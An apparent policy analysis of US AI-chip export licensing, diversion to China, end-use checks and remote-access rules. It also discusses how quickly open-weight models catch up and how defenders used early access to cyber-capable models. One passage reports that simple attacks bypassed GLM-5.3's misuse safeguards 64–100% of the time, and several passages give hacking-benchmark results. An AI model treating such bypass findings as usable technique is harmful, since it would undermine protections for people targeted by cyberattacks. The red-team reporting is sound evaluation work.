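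These departures can't explain most of the increase in the official average, which had already reached 60 days in 2024. Staff shortages may still have contributed to that earlier rise. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The auditors found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, even though new controls on China and Russia and the transfer of some firearms licensing from the State Department had greatly increased its work.

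A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If staff fell by 19% over the same period, each remaining employee had only about 5% more applications to handle, which is too small an increase to explain six-month waits. But headcount doesn't measure lost experience, and nine of the senior officials who left or moved had worked at BIS for a decade or more.

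Decisions by BIS leaders seem to have mattered more. Shortly after the Trump administration took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months. According to several people who spoke to Bloomberg, Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, and previous heads rarely intervened. When companies complained, he reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved.

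The person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and attributed the fall in processed licences to fewer applications and a 43-day government shutdown. But a White House spokesman defended a "hands-on approach" and said the days of rubber-stamping were over. So at least some of the extra scrutiny was deliberate, even if nobody intended it to cause a backlog.

Delays to allies are especially hard to justify on security grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 76-day average covers exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain. The bureau's side replied that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist, so these may be unusually difficult cases. The 38-day average for 2023 is also only a rough comparison, because it covers all exports to all countries. But the 76-day average comes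 from the first half of 2025, when the general pause was in effect for at least part of the time. The pause was a poor way to slow China because it also stopped shipments to allies such as Canada.

BIS approved the H200 licences faster than many others. It had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by 11 May 2026, 154 days after President Trump announced the sales. If companies applied only after the announcement, all of these approvals took less time than the 210-day median in the CSIS survey. The sales had the president's support. An intentional system of delay would have processed them last, because they were among the most sensitive exports BIS handled.

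### Approved chips that stayed outside China

The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 cover applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. BIS approved 26% of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell, on 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, because some applications may still have been pending and companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get.

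BIS seems to have limited the size of orders. The figure 75,000 appears seven times in the list published by EconoTimes. For example, Nvidia could sell that many chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell that many to each of two subsidiaries, one owned by ByteDance and one by Tencent. Nvidia had applied in December to sell Tencent 445,000, so the review in effect refused most of that order, however long it took.

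The review approved sales to some buyers with alleged military links. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

The label "Approved, not shipped" describes the situation on 11 May. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Most of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong.

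| Stage | Number of chips | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 | Sellers and buyers |
| US approvals by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | BIS |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 | Beijing |
| Reported ceiling on Beijing's H200 approvals | Fewer than 200,000 | Beijing |
| H200s received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | Beijing |

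The first two rows include AMD's chips, while the others cover only the H200. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported, or Nvidia had delivered most of it without yet recording the sales.

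China was reluctant to accept the chips even before BIS had approved most of these sales. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese officials wanted companies to depend less on American technology. By July they were telling companies that they could buy limited quantities for training AI models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was admitting the chips under its own import licences. Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

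Both governments were therefore using case-by-case licences for the same chips, at the same time and for different reasons. If both reviews begin together and the buyer needs both approvals, then

delay to the buyer = the longer of the American wait and the Chinese wait

The American review took up to four months from the January rule for the chips approved by 11 May. The first reported deliveries under Chinese import licences came about seven months after the rule. Buyers would still have waited about seven months if BIS had approved every application on the first day, unless Beijing waited for US licences before starting its own review or the American conditions made it more reluctant. Both are possible, since Chinese buyers were holding back orders in February until they knew the conditions.

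On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had chosen to stop shipping licensed chips of this family to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government had issued new export rules the previous day, and that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's first chair, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". A seller that fears the next rule may give up sales that the current one allows, and licensing statistics would not record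 this deterrence.

### What a 210-day wait costs

A late chip is worth less because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. Suppose a company agrees to pay $10 million for chips and waits 210 days for the licence. If performance per dollar improves at an annual rate g, a rival who spends the same amount on the day the chips arrive gets

(1 + g)^(210/365)

times as much computing power. Estimates of the improvement for AI hardware in recent years are around 30–40% a year. At 40%, the result is 1.4^0.575, or about 1.21. The rival gets 21% more computing power, and the company that waited has about 18% less than its money could have bought by then. It is as if the company had lost $1.8 million of its budget.

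The table gives the loss for different waits and rates of improvement. The last row covers roughly the period from the H200's first shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to January 2026. During that period, licences to export the chip to China faced a presumption of denial.

| Wait | Loss if chips improve 30% a year | 40% a year | 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 62 days | 4% | 6% | 8% |
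| 210 days | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| 20 months | 35% | 43% | 54% |

The increase in BIS's official average from 38 to 62 days handicapped buyers very little by this measure. A 210-day wait is a real handicap, but at any of these rates it is less than half as large as the handicap from the 20 months of denial.

The calculation assumes that a buyer can get newer or cheaper chips after waiting, which Chinese companies mostly could not do in 2026. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. If the price rose steadily, it increased by almost 90% over 210 days. The shortage made the H200 more valuable even as it aged, so companies that waited mainly lost the work they could have done with the chips in the meantime.

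### Delay and denial in China's computing power

The approved chips would have been a large addition to China's supply. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number BIS later approved for China. That was an American official's forecast, and Huawei's output may have grown since. Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s, but even that number could have come close to Huawei's forecast output for 2025.

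The review's delay and its limits on quantity can be roughly compared in chip-months, where one chip-month is one chip unavailable for one month. If the licence review held up all 879,868 approved chips for four months, buyers lost about 3.5 million chip-months. If buyers would otherwise have received the 2.6 million chips that BIS had not approved, they lost about 31 million chip-months over a year, nearly nine times as many. Both figures are upper limits, because companies may have asked for more chips than they could use and Beijing would have kept most of the chips out anyway.

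The earlier refusals probably had the largest effect. Between 2022 and 2025, Chinese companies could not lawfully import the best American chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of that period. Buyers probably would not have paid smugglers' markups on that scale if lawful chips had met their needs. The 2026 licence queue came when chips were already scarce and China was itself restricting imports, so the queue probably slowed Chinese AI only a little further.

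Licensing delays may matter more in countries whose governments want the chips. A data centre company in a friendly country faces no import ban at home, so its whole delay comes from the American review, which it usually expects to pass. It may also give American officials less cause for concern than the Chinese companies whose H200 licences those officials hurried through.

Chinese buyers have meanwhile moved to products that don't need the H200 licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to Reuters, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200 but complies with the export rules. Others have used intermediaries, or have put their H200s in data centres outside the mainland, where Beijing's import limits do not apply. For these companies, a long wait for an H200 licence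 delays only the work that weaker cards and overseas data centres cannot do.

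## End-use checks: whether they find diverted chips

In an end-use check, someone visits the buyer to see whether the description in the licence application is true. If officials can catch diversion after a sale, they have less reason to delay it.

### How a check works

Before a shipment, BIS checks whether the buyer exists, has a plausible use for the goods and can keep them secure. Afterwards, it checks whether the goods are still where the buyer said they would be. The inspectors are usually export control officers, who are BIS staff posted to American embassies and consulates, or agents who fly in from the United States. They can ask to see the equipment, compare serial numbers with shipping records, read purchase and resale documents, and interview managers.

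American officials have no power to search premises in another country, so they can only ask to carry out an end-use check. The host government has to consent, and it often sends its own officials along. China's commerce ministry takes part in checks there, so the Chinese government can delay a check by not scheduling it.

Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if the company's government has held up a check for 60 days. Exporters may not use licence exceptions for a company on that list, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence. BIS added 18 companies in April 2025 because it could not confirm their "legitimacy and reliability", and removed five others, Export Compliance Daily reported. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can move a company to the Entity List, where licensing rules are much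 stricter. Export Compliance Daily counted 32 additions to the Entity List in September 2025, some for evading end-use checks.

Both lists penalise a company by making its future purchases harder, so they matter most to a company that expects to keep buying. They don't recover chips that have already gone missing.

### Officers, results and follow-up

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). It had 25 by the time of its budget request for 2027, which would raise the number of officers to more than 65 and add 290 special agents, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, Roll Call reported. The export control officers cover every kind of dual-use export, so they spend only part of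 their time on AI chips.

More visits will help only if BIS acts on the results. In a May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and had not documented its process (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). Some evidence from inspections never reached supervisors for review. BIS did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable result, or finish enforcement action when it could not verify a buyer, so a buyer could fail a check and face no consequences.

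The State Department runs a parallel programme for arms exports, Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials choose which buyers to check, and mostly choose those that worry them, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of all American arms exports that buyers divert.

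The share of end-use checks with unfavourable results can be much higher or lower than the share of buyers who divert goods. Suppose 150 of 5,000 buyers divert their goods, a rate of 3%, and officials check 300 suspicious buyers, including 90 of the diverters. If every check gives the right answer, 30% are unfavourable, ten times the true rate. The share can also be too low, since an inspector may approve a buyer who moves the goods a month later. Some unfavourable results may not involve diversion at all, because the buyer kept poor records or the inspector couldn't confirm what the company does.

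### The odds of visiting a diverted site

If officials choose sites at random and check a fraction p of them, the chance that they visit at least one of n diverted sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site is checked independently with probability p, the chance that none of n diverted sites is checked is (1 − p)^n. With 5% of sites checked and 20 diverted, the chance of checking at least one diverted site is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

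| Share of sites checked | 1 diverted site | 5 diverted sites | 20 diverted sites | 50 diverted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

A modest programme of random checks will probably discover that diversion is happening, but it will miss most of it. If officials check 5% of sites and 20 sites are diverted, they have a 64% chance of visiting at least one of the 20, but on average they will visit only one. The other 19 keep their chips unless the first leads investigators to them. Random checks are also poor at catching a single large diverter, who has a 95% chance of avoiding a visit at the same rate of checking.

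Visits can also miss diversion. If an inspector recognises it only half the time, the effective p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one of the 20 sites drops to 40%. Better information about where to look could easily help more than extra officers. In the earlier example, visiting the 300 suspicious buyers, who are 6% of all buyers, would reach 60% of the diverters.

### How many chips reach China

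Estimates of diversion vary widely because they measure different things. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the total because they include only chips identified explicitly in records.

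Criminal cases suggest far larger volumes. Since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Some of these charges may fail in court, but even $2 billion would be more than 130 times the roughly $15 million that C4ADS documented.

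Epoch AI's estimate is higher still, with diverted chips making up about a third of China's AI computing power. It is the most useful of these figures for judging the controls because it is meant to include undetected diversion, but that also makes it the hardest to verify. The plausible range therefore runs from the hundreds of chips that appear in public records to a large part of the Chinese AI industry's supply.

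Press accounts of two suspected diversion cases do not credit routine end-use checks with the discovery. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that in late 2025 the Justice Department shut down a network that allegedly used false documents and labels to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. After an anonymous tip, Singapore opened a fraud investigation into servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

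Sellers can run checks too. Fortune reports that Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm they still had the servers they bought. A seller knows its customers better than an embassy officer does, but it profits from selling to them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres, shows how much a document-based review can miss. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, and in November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 units. More than half were from the Blackwell series, which the US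 does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

According to the official account, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

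The claims that Megaspeed sent chips to China and that Chinese interests secretly own it are still allegations. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, describes 7Road as owned by the Chinese government and asks Lutnick to investigate. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. If that is right, the missing chips could be in China, or they could be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals, far more than the imports in the customs data.

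Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. But Nvidia sells the chips, which is a reason to want checks that don't depend on the seller.

Ownership determined whether sales to Megaspeed needed a licence. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that, under rules that predate 2025, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Sales to a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent needed none. If Megaspeed's ownership papers were misleading, they would therefore have prevented the licensing review that might have exposed them.

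Resale is a second reason checks can miss diverted chips. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and each company in the chain may know only the company it sells to. Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are in servers. At eight chips per server, Megaspeed's imports would fill about 17,000 servers, which a few visiting agents could not count in a day.

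The on-site check also came late. BIS visited between six and 17 months after it opened its investigation. By then, Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Another 17 months later, the public still didn't know where all of them were.

### The rule of November 2026

Even an accurate count of Megaspeed's chips would not have shown who was using them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import, and an inspector would still find every chip in the right place.

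On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to close this gap. The rule took effect three days later, before the public could comment. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

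The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers linked data centres that share work, so splitting chips between connected buildings does not avoid the threshold. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence even if the original purchase did not require one. These rules respond directly to problems like those in the Megaspeed case, but they still rely on private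 companies to identify the real owners behind records that investigators have spent two years examining.

A data centre that was already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or it may face restrictions on future exports. An ordinary licence review can take that long or longer, so a data centre that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

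### Lawful buyers in five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The 90-day period does not apply to buyers in these countries, so shipments to them need a licence now, apart from a conditional 30-day allowance for some already on their way.

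Most of these buyers previously needed no licence, so the whole wait is new. The rule sets no review time for them. They would wait about two months at BIS's 2025 average, or about four and a half if they wait as long as the CSIS respondents for whom China isn't a main market. If chips improve by 40% a year, as in the earlier calculation, these waits would be equivalent to losing 6% and 12% of a buyer's budget, respectively. Those losses are moderate for a company that can plan around them. But many new applications could lengthen the queue for everyone, particularly while BIS is short of experienced licensing officers.

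American companies avoid the wait because the licence requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and someone files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia at once, while a Malaysian competitor waits for permission. Some customers may rent from the American company in the meantime and never come back. The exemption depends on the company's nationality, not on an inspection of its data centre, though the American company may deserve more trust.

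Small buyers may also be worse off than under the abandoned AI diffusion rule, which exempted small orders. The new rule's summary mentions no such exemption for the five countries. The rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, which gives their governments a reason to cooperate with inspectors. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

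The rule will delay Chinese developers only if officials enforce it. Two days before the rule came out, the Commerce Department was already under pressure for delaying controls on Nvidia chips (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*).

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification would let a chip help prove where it is without a visit. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

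greatest distance in km = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. Southern China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because network congestion can also delay replies from a chip that hasn't been diverted, but it would be a reason to send an inspector.

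This would raise p in the formula for inspection odds from a few per cent to nearly 100% for chips that have the feature, and it could repeat the check daily. It would add almost no delay for lawful buyers. Officials could have used it to test the reported gap in Megaspeed's inventory within hours. They would still have needed to investigate who owned the company and check its customer records to learn who was renting its chips.

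Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills, some of them on advanced chips, according to Roll Call. Like the DNA screening bills, these bills will lapse if they do not become law by January 2027.

Nvidia objects to government-mandated controls in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that customers would lose trust in American technology. The objection is strongest against a remote off switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour for chips in the wrong country. A chip that only answers a timed message gives an attacker less to exploit, but any added function can have flaws. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features in the H20. Buyers who distrust the feature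 might choose a Chinese chip instead, which would weaken the control in the countries where the United States most wants to sell.

The signing key also has to stay secret. If someone extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so occasional visits would still be necessary. Chips already in use may lack suitable hardware or need new software that a smuggler has no reason to install, so location verification would do little to find chips already in China.

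## How long a delay lasts once a model exists, and whether the time is used

Location checks work for chips but not for models, which people can copy or use from another country. Compliance rules on a finished model therefore work only until there is an equivalent model that the rules don't cover, usually an open-weight one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight release on a general capability index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Developers may have reached the same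 scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag longer.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first five months of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

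The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

The amount of progress a month of lag represents can also vary. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* puts Moonshot's previous model at least four months behind and probably six, fewer than before, but adds that "the months are denser now." Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so their lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open-weight models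 double it every 3.9 months and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, but one strong closed release could undo that forecast.

Hacking has been measured more than any other dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models compare than of what an attacker could do to a well-defended company.

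In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described a similar gap on three newer networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Measured by | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
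| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leaders, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, as Digital Watch reports | General | DeepSeek V4 (tested April 2026) | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | About 5 months |

### The falling cost of catching up

These lags are how long the first developer takes to catch up. Others follow as the cost falls, and estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. The image classifiers that Narayanan and Kapoor cited became 44 times cheaper to train over seven years. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the cost of reaching a fixed capability may now fall 60-fold a year, though its data imply closer to 16-fold for some capability levels.

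If matching a model costs $100 million today, the cost after a delay would be:

| Rate of decline | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 times over seven years | $96 million | $76 million | $58 million |
| 16 times a year | $79 million | $25 million | $6 million |
| 60 times a year | $71 million | $13 million | $2 million |

At any of these rates, few new developers could afford to catch up after one month, but thousands of companies could after a year at the faster rates. A delay therefore has to hold back only a few well-funded developers at first, but many more as it goes on.

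Running a model also gets cheaper. AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For an older pair, the cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use list prices from competing companies, so they partly reflect profit margins. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

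### Two studies of blocked access to ChatGPT

Governments and companies have also tried to keep hosted models out of particular countries. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT, and the service returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days, then recovered while the ban was still in place. Internet search and network data also showed more use of tools for getting around blocks.

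The 50% drop is hard to believe. ChatGPT was only four months old, so many programmers would not yet have depended on it, and two days is a short time to measure an effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later paper on the same ban, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less of their routine work. If output never halved, we can't use its recovery to infer how quickly programmers regained access. The evidence that people looked for ways around the ban is stronger.

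Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, including China and Russia. They trained software to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific preprint abstracts. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of the abstracts, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. The difference appeared before any major Chinese alternative was widely and legally available.

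Scientists in the restricted countries may have wanted ChatGPT more, because many were writing in a foreign language. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. But they could not observe how much scientists in those countries would have used ChatGPT without the restriction. They also could not determine from an abstract's wording whether the author in China or a co-author in Canada had edited it. The study is good evidence that the restriction did not keep ChatGPT out of science, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

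In both cases, almost anyone in most other countries could use the service. Invitation-only access is harder to get around, and there is some evidence that it slows imitators. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot released its weights in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed none of 41 especially hard hacking tasks, while one of the newest closed models completed 20.

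The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's lag. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which it cannot do if a rival shows those answers only to selected partners. GLM-5.2 fits this account. CAISI found it about six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking, where it matched a model that anyone could use. But Moonshot may have given hacking a low priority. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and released it a month after Kimi K3, with much stronger hacking skills.

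### What a 30-day review can add

Under a voluntary White House framework, the government can examine some closed models for up to 30 days before release. That is nearly half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day general lag and about a fifth of its five-month lag on hacking. How much preparation time a review adds depends on whether attackers can misuse the hosted service after release.

Let R be the time from defenders' first access to general release, and L the time from that first access to the release of an equivalent open-weight model. Then

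preparation time = the smaller of R and L, if attackers can misuse the hosted service

preparation time = L, if the provider's safeguards stop them

Suppose R is one month and L is five. Defenders then have one month to prepare if the safeguards fail and five if they hold. The review does not cause most of those five months, though it might lengthen L a little by delaying when imitators can start copying the model's answers.

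Defenders also need access to the model during the review. If only government testers have it, a software company cannot use it during those 30 days to look for flaws in its own products. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework does not cover open-weight models, even though their release ends the preparation time if safeguards on hosted models hold.

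In August 2026, Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in simulated tests by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, attackers using simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

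### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders use the time a delay gives them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, though a government order briefly took it off the market that month. The partners' lead over attackers was probably longer than nine weeks, because Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse.

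Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The lead was mostly in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws.

Competitors narrowed the gap quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, and concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. But a difference of one run in ten means little, and some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one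 Glasswing partners received. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of trend.

If progress had stayed on trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. Open-weight models four to seven months behind would have followed between March and June 2027. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks in November. The dates are rough because the two organisations used different tests, but defenders seem to have lost most of the extra time that a seven-month leap might have given them.

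Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time, which is at least 57 a day even if spread over the whole period from April to late September. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of its usual security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities added to public records was 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times that average in May.

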